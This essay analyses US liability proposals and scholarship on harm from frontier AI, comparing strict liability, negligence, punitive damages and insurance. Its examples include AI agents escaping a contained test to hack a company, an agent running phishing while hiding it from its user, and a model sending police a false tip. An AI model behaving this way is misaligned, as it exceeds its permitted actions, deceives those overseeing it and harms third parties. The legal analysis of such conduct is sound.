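Suppose the test is worth $150,000 to the developer. The developer would run it under Hawley and Murphy's bill, because monitoring costs only $50,000, but not under Trahan's draft, because the full cost is $250,000. Cancelling the test is the right result if nobody else benefits from it. But tests of dangerous abilities can warn governments and other companies about what a model might do. If that warning is worth more than $100,000 to them, the test should go ahead, and strict liability would stop it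 unless someone paid the developer for that benefit.

This is a drawback of applying strict liability to safety tests, but it is smaller than it looks, because a developer that skips the test and releases the model anyway will be liable for any harm the model does after release. Skipping the test saves money only if the developer expects that harm to be small or difficult to trace.

#### The SAFE AI Act

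The SAFE AI Act is mainly a regulatory bill with a liability rule attached. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block models that seem unacceptably dangerous. The evaluators would test models before release and also before companies use them internally, a kind of use that products liability does not cover.

Hashim and colleagues call its liability provision ambitious because developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. On that description, liability depends on what the model did, not on how careful the developer was. This is close to vicarious liability, with the model in place of an employee. The provision would need to define "unintended" carefully. If a customer tells an agent to hack a rival, the customer intended the hack but the developer did not, and they could disagree about whether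 the rule applies.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also promises civil penalties for companies that break the safety rules. States could adopt stronger protections of their own. Penalties can apply even when a developer's poor containment has not yet hurt anyone. Liability compensates victims and gives developers a reason to take precautions that no evaluator has thought to require.

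The Act's emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem.

#### Four incidents under the three proposals

AI systems can also harm outsiders by helping human attackers. At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the cybersecurity company Dragos described a model that had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network. Unlike in the Hugging Face case, a human intended the crime, so the existing statute covers the attacker. The open question is whether the developer should also pay. The table applies each proposal to that incident and three others.

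| Incident | Hawley and Murphy | Trahan | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape from a poorly contained test and hack a company | Developer liable | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| Agents escape from a carefully contained test and hack a company | Not liable | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a water utility | Developer liable if its safeguards were unreasonable | Depends on whether a court blames the model or the criminal | Probably not liable, because the criminal intended the attack |
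| A model under test sends the police a false tip, and they arrest an innocent person | Not liable, because this is not hacking | Developer probably liable | Developer probably liable |

Hawley and Murphy's bill is the narrowest of the three, but it may handle criminal misuse best, since it bases liability directly on whether the developer should have made the model harder to misuse. The other two would do more for victims of accidents. Congress could combine them by holding developers strictly liable for what their agents do without instructions, and liable for negligence when a person uses a model to commit a crime. A court would then only have to decide which kind of incident had occurred, though some would be hard to classify, such as when an agent breaks the law to carry out a lawful instruction.

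None of the three deals with a developer that cannot pay damages. That omission would matter a great deal if agents disabled a power grid, though it hardly matters for one break-in at a technology company.

The criminal part of Hawley and Murphy's bill would not apply to the July break-in either, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it. The sponsors of all three proposals could try again in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both houses. The AI LEAD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee says would let individuals and groups of victims sue in federal court, is in the same position.

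## The proposal to make frontier AI developers strictly liable

Lori Trahan's draft would make AI developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the most detailed case for such a rule. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the problem that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. His plan now combines strict liability with insurance requirements and an unusual use of punitive damages, according to an announcement of his February talk (Harvard College, 2026).

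### What negligence leaves out

Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI model reliably safe, so a developer can follow every standard practice and still release something dangerous. Suppose a company completes the usual safety training and testing, and a criminal then bypasses the safeguards and uses the model for a huge internet scam. Weil thinks the company would probably not be liable for negligence, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Anthropic gave this argument some support in 2024, when it told California lawmakers that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research".

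A strictly liable developer would have a reason to look for something better than standard practice, or to wait until it existed. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil describes a company that delays a release for six months because better tools for understanding the model are coming.

Victims also struggle to prove what a developer should have done differently, because the evidence is usually inside the company. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives an example in which even the company's records might not help. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities, and it hides this from the user, who has done nothing careless. The victims would have to identify a specific precaution the developer could have taken that would have stopped the agent, and there may not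 have been one.

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, S0358, that would have made the developer pay in this case. The victims would have had to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct. If the tort required intent, the court would have presumed that the agent had the same intent the court would infer from a human's conduct, though the developer could have tried to rebut that presumption. Adding a similar presumption to the federal hacking statute would remove the main obstacle to using that statute to sue over the Hugging Face break-in.

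The bill died in June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025). In February 2026, state representatives introduced another bill on AI developers' liability, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026). Gilrein (2026), writing for the industry group TechNet, objected that companies lose their incentive to invest in safety if they must pay damages no matter how careful they are. But a company that can afford the damages still has that incentive, because safer models cause fewer accidents for it to pay for.

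Weil's most important point is that courts would probably check whether a developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a capable model when so little was known about controlling it. Courts already treat driving this way, and rarely ask whether a car journey was worth the danger to other people.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release of a product negligent in itself. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He adds that a developer who told a jury that it could not make its model safer would invite punitive damages. In the lawsuits he examined, developers instead argued that they had taken reasonable precautions. His examples show that Weil's claim is too broad, but a drug that nobody should take is an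 extreme case. A jury would find it much harder to condemn the release of a model that helps millions of people and carries a small chance of disaster.

Another advantage of strict liability is that people don't have to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is. A regulator that misjudges the danger will write rules that are too strict or too weak. Under strict liability, a developer that believes its model is safe can release it and expect to pay no damages. The public then relies on the developer's judgement, which is one reason Weil also wants insurers involved.

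### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Courts could adopt strict liability without new legislation by classifying frontier AI as abnormally dangerous. A judge, not a jury, would make that decision. The table applies the six factors that the Restatement (Second) of Torts lists for making it.

| Factor | For strict liability | Against |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Agents have already broken into other organisations' systems | Most uses harm nobody |
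| Harm likely to be great | A model could help someone make a bioweapon or shut down a power grid | No model has yet caused a disaster on that scale |
| Care cannot eliminate the risk | Nobody knows how to make very capable models reliably safe | Developers can restrict access, monitor users and isolate tests |
| Uncommon | Only a few companies build frontier models | A very large number of people use them |
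| Inappropriate place | A model online can reach hospitals and utilities | This factor suits activities with a fixed location, such as blasting |
| Dangers outweigh value | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have themselves warned of extinction | Models help with medicine, research and ordinary work |

Courts usually start by asking whether care can eliminate the risk, as Posner did with the leaking tank car. Renee Henson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Abnormally Dangerous Activity*, argues that care cannot eliminate the risk of some uses of AI. Her main example is a tool that hospitals used to choose patients for extra medical help. A 2019 study found that the tool passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected, because it predicted patients' costs instead of their medical needs. Henson reasons that doctors could not have corrected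 an error that the tool's creators had missed.

Doctors could not find the error, but a more careful designer could have prevented it by choosing a better measure of need, so Posner would probably have left this case to negligence. Henson's reasoning fits frontier models better, because their developers cannot list everything a model might do, let alone test it all.

The Restatement (Third) test is harder to meet. A model that could help make a bioweapon might pose the highly significant risk of physical harm that the test requires, but frontier AI development would also have to be uncommon. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread as more companies learn to build capable models, which would make frontier AI look more common. Even if only one company developed frontier AI, the activity might count as common if its effects were as pervasive as a gas company's.

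Ramakrishnan also points out that courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things, such as gun makers, rather than use them. This is a serious obstacle to suing a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run or modify a copy. It is less of an obstacle when the developer runs the model on its own computers and charges for access, because that developer is more like a blasting contractor working for a client than a shop selling dynamite.

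A court could limit strict liability to AI systems with especially dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line clearly. If the ability to attack a power grid by computer is abnormally dangerous, he asks, what about the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code? He thinks a court could answer only by comparing risks, which negligence law already does more openly. However, explosive charges also vary in size, and courts have still applied strict liability to blasting.

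Frontier AI would probably fail the newer test and could pass or fail the older one. Either way, Weil (2024) would prefer legislatures to impose strict liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* explains that developers change their behaviour because they expect to be liable, and that a statute can create that expectation before the first accident.

### Damages for disasters that did not happen

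Strict liability does little to prevent disasters so large that victims could not collect damages, because the developer might be bankrupt, the courts might not be working, or nobody might be left to sue. Weil proposes making the developer pay earlier, when its model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident costing $10 million, which the developer can pay. It also carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 billion, which the developer cannot pay. The expected harm from the disaster is

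$10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $1 million

If courts add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer expects to pay

$1 billion ÷ 1,000 = $1 million

The developer therefore bears the full cost of the larger risk, even though it would never pay for the disaster itself.

#### Preventing only the small accidents

This fails if the developer can prevent the small accidents without making the disaster any less likely. Suppose a $200,000 filter reduces the chance of the small accident to 1 in 10,000 but does nothing about the disaster. The filter prevents only $9,000 of expected harm, so it is a waste of money for society. But it saves the developer about $900,000 in expected punitive damages, so the developer will buy it. The developer then expects to pay only $100,000 in punitive damages, even though the expected harm from the disaster is still $1 million.

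Weil's reply is that the award should not be a fixed sum. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages S in each case:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters that nobody could compensate, CP is the harm to this claimant, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The last part of the formula matters only if there is more than one kind of small accident.

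In the example, N is $1 million, CP is $10 million and CT is $10,000, so the award is $1 billion. If the developer buys the filter, CT falls to $1,000 and the award rises to $10 billion. The developer still expects to pay $1 million in punitive damages, so it no longer gains by buying the filter. A precaution that halved the chance of the disaster would halve N and save the developer $500,000.

The formula gives this result only if CT is the harm a sensible person would have expected before the release. Weil suggests that courts could estimate CT from the harm the model actually caused. Here that harm is $10 million, so the award would fall to $1 million. The developer would then expect to pay $1,000 for a $1 million risk.

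The last part of the formula compares different kinds of accident. EP measures how much precautions against this kind of accident also reduce the risk of disaster. It is 1 if halving the expected harm from these accidents also halves the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if it reduces that risk by only 10%. EA is the average for all the accidents. Suppose a model's factual mistakes score 0.2, its attempts to deceive people score 1, and both do the same expected harm. The average is 0.6, and for each dollar of harm a victim of deception would receive five times as much in punitive damages as a victim of a mistake. This gives the developer more reason to work on preventing deception, which is more likely to lead to a disaster.

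#### How many warnings would there be?

The formula does not help if the developer cannot pay the award. In the example, the filter raises the award to $10 billion, which is as much as the disaster would cost and more than the developer could pay. If the developer prevented all the small accidents, no court would have a case in which to award punitive damages.

Weil accepts that his plan needs small accidents to be much more common than disasters. If there are 1,000 small accidents for every disaster, punitive damages can cover a disaster 1,000 times larger than the most a developer could insure against, but if there are ten, the multiple falls to ten. He sees no strong reason to expect small accidents to be rare, but suggests that if they are, governments might have to approve models before release. His optimism is questionable because small failures embarrass a company and drive away customers,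 which gives developers commercial reasons to fix them first, whether or not doing so makes a disaster less likely.

#### Estimating the risk

A jury would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that specialists first test whether a model could cause each kind of disaster, and then how likely it would be to do so. The jury should base its estimate on what the developer knew or should have known when it released the model. Juries' estimates would not need to be accurate in every case, as long as they were not consistently too high or too low.

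Experts disagree greatly about these risks. If one witness puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the award in the example could be $1 billion or $10 million. Weil answers that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and before an accident has revealed anything about the model. But a jury has to choose a specific number, while a regulator that wants to require a cheap precaution only needs to know that the risk is large enough to justify it.

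Existing law is another barrier, because punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts rarely approve awards many times larger than the compensation. Weil illustrates his plan with a drug trial in which an AI system deceives 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, and a jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages, or 200 times the compensation. State courts can change their own rules on punitive damages, but the constitutional limits would remain.

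### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a bill for state legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous, which would spare courts from applying either Restatement test. Developers would be strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

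- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness for at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months.

Deaths and injuries count toward the bill's threshold if they come from one event or from all of a developer's models over twelve months. The twelve-month total could in principle include deaths linked to chatbots, but a family like the Raines would need to show that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths within a year, and it is difficult to prove that they caused even one. The bill would probably not help Hugging Face either, because the break-in was far too small. Victims of smaller accidents could still sue under existing law.

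The bill does not include the punitive damages for near misses that Weil proposes, so it applies only after a catastrophe, when a developer is least likely to be able to pay. It should work best for the smallest disasters it covers. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so 100 deaths come to about $1 billion, which a large developer could pay.

#### Who would pay

Every frontier developer that contributed to the harmful model would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any of them. Suppose one company builds a model, another retrains it, and the retrained model causes $2 billion of harm. A court assigns 30% of the responsibility to the first company and 70% to the second, but the second has only $400 million. The first company would have to pay $1.6 billion instead of $600 million. Joint liability would therefore give developers a reason to check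 the finances and safety practices of the companies they work with.

Developers that release a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or modified version within five years. Because they cannot recall the weights, the prospect of paying for harm caused by other people's versions might persuade them to test more thoroughly or not to release the weights. But an American victim might collect nothing from a foreign developer with no assets in the United States. Weil suggests treaties requiring countries to enforce one another's court judgments.

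The bill exempts cloud providers, toolmakers, universities, ordinary users, and businesses that use or resell someone else's model, unless they belong to the developer's corporate group. Developers could not use contracts to pass their liability under the bill to exempt parties. This resembles the channelling of nuclear liability to reactor operators, but it is less complete because victims could still sue exempt parties for negligence or under other laws.

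#### What the computing threshold does

Under the bill, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has a general-purpose model capable of causing catastrophic harm. The bill puts the 10²⁶ figure in brackets, so each state could choose its own threshold.

A high threshold excludes small companies, but it is based on the computing used to train a model, not on what the model can do. A developer with more efficient training methods could build a very capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

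The bill could still cover a model trained with less computing than the threshold, because its text applies the threshold to the company. One training run above the limit would make a developer liable for all its frontier models, including those that took less computing. But *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) summarizes the threshold as a test of each model. If a legislature wrote the law that way, any model trained with less computing would be exempt, however dangerous it was.

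Even under the bill's actual text, a company that used efficient methods for all its models might never reach the computing threshold. It would be better to drop that threshold and rely on the model's abilities. This is easier under a liability law than a licensing law, because a licensing agency would have to judge those abilities in advance, while a court can look at what the model has already done. A computing threshold reassures small developers that the law does not apply to them, but an exemption based on company size would do the same.

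### Could developers pay?

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a possible $200 billion catastrophe and three safety programmes that would make it less likely. The table shows the total cost of each programme to society and its cost to strictly liable developers with different amounts to lose.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Cost to developer with $5 billion | Cost to developer with $40 billion |
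|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $800 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $410 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $250 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million | $240 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but a developer with $5 billion would choose the basic one, because it can't lose more than $5 billion however much harm it does. A developer needs more than $8 billion at stake before it prefers the advanced programme, and more than $37.5 billion, though not the full $200 billion, before it prefers the comprehensive one. Strict liability could therefore work well for a company as rich as Google but badly for a smaller rival with an equally dangerous model.

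Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives here, because a careful developer can escape liability. In his example, however, negligence improves the behaviour of the developer with $5 billion only if courts require less care than the Hand formula does. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would adopt it, since it costs $50 million and the developer would expect to pay $60 million with the basic one. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive programme, because the extra $150 million it costs prevents $800 million of expected harm. The developer would ignore that standard and keep the basic programme.

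The Future of Life Institute's bill would make it harder for a rich company to avoid liability by giving dangerous work to a subsidiary with few assets, as some chemical companies may have done. Liability would extend to any parent or affiliate that controls AI development day to day. Passive investors would not be liable, so they could still lose no more than they had invested.

### The insurance market in 2025 and 2026

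Insurance could make more money available to pay claims, but insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In the past, a business's ordinary policies might cover harm from AI because they did not mention AI. Fenwick describes a shift towards policies that either cover AI explicitly or, more often, exclude it.

In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many American insurers use, added three optional exclusions to its general business policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reprints the definition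 of generative AI, which includes any trained model that can create text, images, audio, video or code.

By July, more insurers had asked state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, but nobody yet knew how many would use them (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)). Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for that article, expected most kinds of business insurance to include some version of them. She also thought some insurers might charge extra for AI risks instead, because customers would resist losing the cover. Insurers are cautious partly because lawsuits are rising. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related suits increased by 137% between 2024 and 2025.

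Jones Day (2026) notes that other policies, such as cyber or property insurance, might still cover a business whose AI logistics system fails and disrupts its supplies. All of this mainly concerns businesses that use AI. A frontier developer would need far more cover for a catastrophe. Weil told AXRP in 2024 that the largest insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. At $10 million a life, that would pay for about 1,000 deaths. His original paper had assumed developers could insure against as much as $1 trillion of harm.

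#### Compulsory cover

Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous. A developer that could not persuade an insurer to cover its model, or investors to put up the money instead, could not release it. This would give a more cautious party a say in whether to release the model, and the developer would start paying for the risk as soon as it did. Regulators would have to estimate how much harm each model could do, and insurers would need tests good enough to tell safe developers from careless ones, or both would pay the same premium.

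In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) consider how the available insurance should affect how much liability is reasonable. Weil rejects the argument that AI developers should not be liable for more than they can insure, which was the reasoning behind the original cap on nuclear liability. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but cannot write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI model safe. He concludes that a cap would remove the developer's incentive to prevent the worst disasters without putting anything reliable in its place.

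Weil would instead start with a low estimate of what insurers can cover and raise it if a developer found more cover. If a developer could buy $100 billion of cover, ordinary damages would deal with harm up to that amount, and punitive damages with the risk of greater harm. But nuclear insurers at first offered only $60 million, and sixty years later they still offered less than $500 million. If AI insurers are as cautious, a requirement of $100 billion would amount to a ban for any developer whose investors could not provide the money. Weil would accept that result for a model that nobody was willing to insure. A government that wanted the model released anyway would have to require less cover or provide some of it itself.

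## The case for governing AI development by negligence

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence should remain the main liability rule for companies that build general-purpose AI models. But he thinks courts should repair two gaps in it, and he doubts that liability of any kind can manage the largest risks without regulation. His argument starts with the range of uses for a single model, which can teach programming, suggest a diagnosis, run an online shop and help a criminal. He thinks a flexible duty of reasonable care suits this variety better than a rule designed for a single dangerous activity such as blasting.

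### Misuse by other people

Suppose a beginner learns programming from an AI model and uses the skill to steal from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. A rule that made developers pay for all the harm their models enable would cover the theft, since it would not have happened without the lessons. Ramakrishnan thinks almost every court would reject that result, because the developer only offered a good tutor.

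In his next example, a university obtains a copy of a model and carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. If the original developer had to pay even though it had no reason to distrust the university, it might stop supplying universities, much as DuPont stopped supplying implant makers. Courts have been reluctant to hold the makers of sound components strictly liable for other companies' defective products, partly because nobody can insure against every possible use of a component. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a valve or a sheet of plastic.

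Under negligence, a judge can limit liability by ruling that the defendant owed no duty in a certain kind of case. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold valid driving licences. The judge can still allow a strong claim to proceed. Ramakrishnan would not protect a developer that failed to install readily available monitoring that would have caught strong signs of a user's distress.

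These examples are a strong objection to a rule that few people propose, since even under strict liability courts often excuse a defendant from liability for someone else's unforeseeable crime. The Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would not have covered the coding tutor either, because the user intended the theft. The examples are a better objection to Trahan's draft if it lets courts decide, without considering fault, when a developer should pay for a criminal's use of its model.

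### What a chatbot will answer

A useful answer can lead to harm even when nobody misuses it or does anything else wrong. Ramakrishnan imagines a medical chatbot that helps doctors and patients with diagnosis. If it invents plainly false information, he finds it plausible that the developer should pay without proof of fault. But it could also suggest a reasonable diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, as careful doctors sometimes do, and the patient could die. A developer that had to pay for every such mistake might withdraw the chatbot, even if it saved many more patients than it harmed.

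Liability also affects smaller decisions, such as how cautiously a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Developers can control this fairly well by training the model on examples and written principles. Suppose a chatbot's answers to such questions are worth $5 million a year to users, who pay the developer $500,000 for them. A few users use the answers to harm themselves, at an expected cost of $2 million. The answers do $3 million more good than harm, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1.5 million by providing them, so it would make the chatbot refuse. Under negligence, a court that weighed the benefits correctly would find the answers reasonable, and the developer would keep providing them.

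Liability rules could also change which markets developers choose. Some people who use consumer chatbots have serious mental illnesses, so these chatbots expose their developers to more lawsuits than equally profitable services for businesses. Strict liability would push developers towards business customers more strongly than negligence would.

Ramakrishnan makes a similar argument about models that find flaws in software. Attackers can use these models to break into computers, but defenders can use them to repair the flaws first. Once many such models exist, publishing another might help defenders more than attackers, but a strictly liable developer would pay for the damage from attacks and receive nothing for the repairs. He accepts that nobody yet knows which side will benefit more.

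### Should a harmful business pay its way?

An English judge gave the classic reply in 1880, in a case about a traction engine. He said that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does, "it is mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Ramakrishnan answers that liability drives unprofitable businesses from the market but also influences many choices about what a successful product will do. He adds that markets can lose products that people badly need, as happened when vaccine makers faced many lawsuits.

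The dose example shows a weakness in his first answer. The people who benefit from the chatbot's answers are the developer's customers. If they value the answers at $5 million, the developer could raise its price enough to cover the $2 million of harm, and a rival whose chatbot refused to answer would lose business. His argument works better when a developer cannot charge for the benefit, for instance because the chatbot is free or the benefit goes to people who never use it. He expects a general-purpose technology to produce many such benefits but does not estimate their size. The vaccine example is not decisive either, because the manufacturers would still have had to pay to defend themselves under negligence.

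Shavell and Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise AI development to compensate developers for benefits they are not paid for. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change a model's answers, as the dose example shows.

| Rule | Developer's result from answering | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts find the answers reasonable | Gains $500,000 | Answers |
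| Strict liability | Loses $1.5 million | Refuses |
| Strict liability, with a general grant of $2 million | Loses $1.5 million, since the grant comes either way | Refuses |
| Strict liability, with $2 million for giving these answers | Gains $500,000 | Answers |

Only the last subsidy works, and a legislature would need a separate one for each kind of answer. He thinks a legislature is unlikely to create such a scheme and would find it hard to run.

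Ramakrishnan's reply to the subsidy proposal is convincing, but negligence requires much of the same information. A jury has to decide whether an answer's benefits justified its risks, and it sees the person who was hurt but none of the people who were helped. Ramakrishnan recognises that mistaken verdicts and legal costs could also make developers too cautious under negligence. He suggests that judges should dismiss many weak claims before they reach a jury. This would protect useful answers, but some people with good claims would have them dismissed too.

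### Proving that carelessness caused the harm

A negligence claimant must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the model did. Suppose a developer skips a safety test and its model later gives someone dangerous advice. The victim must show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or kept it off the market. Weil considers this a reason for strict liability, under which the victim would not have to prove either point.

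Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a manufacturer fails to warn about a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have followed a warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in a 1998 case about an overdose of a prescribed drug. He reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In another case, a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still awarded full damages.

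Judges are more willing to find causation when they have seen strong evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability, a claimant might not present such evidence. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges might then dismiss more claims for lack of causation, though he calls this speculative.

These cases weaken Weil's objection but do not remove it. They mostly help a victim who already has good evidence that the developer was careless, and they depend on a sympathetic judge. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove carelessness at all. Neither rule makes it much easier to show that the model had any effect, which is the main difficulty for families who blame a chatbot for a suicide.

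### Wrongs that negligence does not reach

The first gap Ramakrishnan finds concerns financial or emotional harm. If a carelessly tested AI sales agent defrauds a customer, or a chatbot traumatises a child with sexual messages, the victim usually has no negligence claim under existing law.

He illustrates the problem with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and says things about share prices that sound intelligent, and a listener loses money by following its advice. The trader owes the listener nothing, however foreseeable the loss was. Current law would treat the developer of the fraudulent sales agent the same way, although almost everyone would see a difference between the two cases.

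Liberty is another interest that negligence protects poorly. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to identify suspected shoplifters and lock the doors, and the agent malfunctions and traps someone who has done nothing suspicious. False imprisonment normally requires intent, and nobody at the shop or the developer intended to detain an innocent customer.

Ramakrishnan argues that courts should recognise a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did it. A broader duty would cover too much. If developers had to avoid causing any severe distress, users could sue when a company retired a chatbot they had grown attached to. Some people described grief when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in 2025. If everyone had to avoid enabling fraud, victims could sue the person who taught the fraudster to program.

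He gives several reasons for singling out developers. They made the agent, and many have promised governments that they will guard against this kind of behaviour. Courts have also taken a similar step. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank knew or should have known that he might commit fraud.

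This duty could help Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, but forces the company to spend heavily on investigation and security. A court could borrow the federal hacking statute's idea of what is wrongful and require developers to take care that their models don't act that way. Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, though it would still have to prove carelessness. The proposal is less predictable than a statute, because judges would have to decide separately whether to include each kind of wrong. Ramakrishnan finds it hard to say, for example, whether a developer should be liable when its model publishes a user's secrets.

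### Letting the model's behaviour prove carelessness

The second gap concerns evidence. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family can probably find proof of carelessness eventually, but the expense of searching for it may lead them to accept a low settlement or not to sue. Expert witnesses are also hard to find, because many specialists outside the leading developers used to work for them and may still own shares in them, and independent testers depend on the developers for access to models.

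Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction rule. If a claimant shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the jury may infer without further evidence that the developer was careless. He suggests defining a malfunction as behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it, as behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety, or as behaviour that the developer had specifically tried to prevent.

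The table applies both of his changes to the earlier examples.

| Incident | Existing negligence law | Negligence with both changes | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical chatbot makes a reasonable but mistaken diagnosis | Patient must prove carelessness | Patient must prove carelessness | Developer pays |
| A medical chatbot invents a dangerous dose | Patient must prove carelessness | Jury may infer carelessness | Developer pays |
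| A sales agent defrauds a customer | Usually no claim | Jury may infer carelessness | Developer pays, if the rule covers financial loss |
| A beginner uses coding lessons to steal | Probably no claim | Probably no claim | Depends on whether the court blames only the thief |

In the second and third rows, the changes move a long way towards strict liability. Jurors who have just read a chatbot's messages encouraging a child to die may be easily persuaded that its developer was careless, and most developers would probably settle. Ramakrishnan also mentions a stronger version, even closer to strict liability, in which the developer has to prove that it took reasonable care, as some courts have required under *res ipsa loquitur*.

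Negligence would still differ somewhat from strict liability, because a developer could defend itself with its test results, staff training and release decisions. Courts could judge this conduct without understanding a model's inner workings, just as they judge a careless driver without understanding the driver's brain. A very careful developer would therefore keep some chance of winning, which Ramakrishnan considers important for the incentives of developers that could not pay damages in full. But that chance may be too small to have much effect if juries nearly always side with victims of a malfunction.

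He accepts that the malfunction rule loses some benefits of negligence. When claimants have to prove carelessness, they investigate companies and publicise what they find, and the harm to a company's reputation can deter it more than paying damages. He thinks most of these benefits would remain, because evidence of serious misconduct would still increase the damages. The Raines, for instance, allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT's GPT-4o model to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers.

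Ramakrishnan is even open to strict products liability for these malfunctions. He and Weil therefore disagree less about rogue agents than their preferred rules suggest. They mainly disagree about models that work as well as anyone could reasonably expect and still hurt people.

### Reasons not to look for danger

A developer that tests its model for dangerous behaviour can use the results to show that it was careful, but a claimant can use them to show that the model causes harm and that the developer knew, which may justify punitive damages. Makers of toxic chemicals have faced this problem for decades, but regulators can order them to test their products anyway. Ramakrishnan considers the problem especially serious for AI, because developers employ most of the people who could discover the risks and no comparable regulator makes developers look for them.

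Suppose a hidden flaw in an AI model will cause $10 million of harm, but victims will be able to trace only a tenth of it to the model. The developer's cheapest choice is not to look for the flaw. If it doesn't investigate, it expects to pay $1 million, whereas finding and fixing the flaw would cost $2 million. If it found the flaw and left it alone, its records might help victims trace all the harm, in which case it would owe $10 million.

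Strict liability improves this incentive in one way and worsens it in another. The developer's knowledge matters less because victims don't have to prove fault, although it can still lead to punitive damages. But evidence that the model caused the harm hurts the developer more, because victims need little else to win.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing whether to publish a model's weights. If it runs the model on its own computers, its records may show that a criminal used the model for a cyberattack. If it publishes the weights, the victims may never find out which model the criminal used. Strict liability and negligence therefore both reward publication, the riskier choice. But under negligence, the developer also has to consider that a jury might call publication careless, and he argues that strict liability has no similar deterrent.

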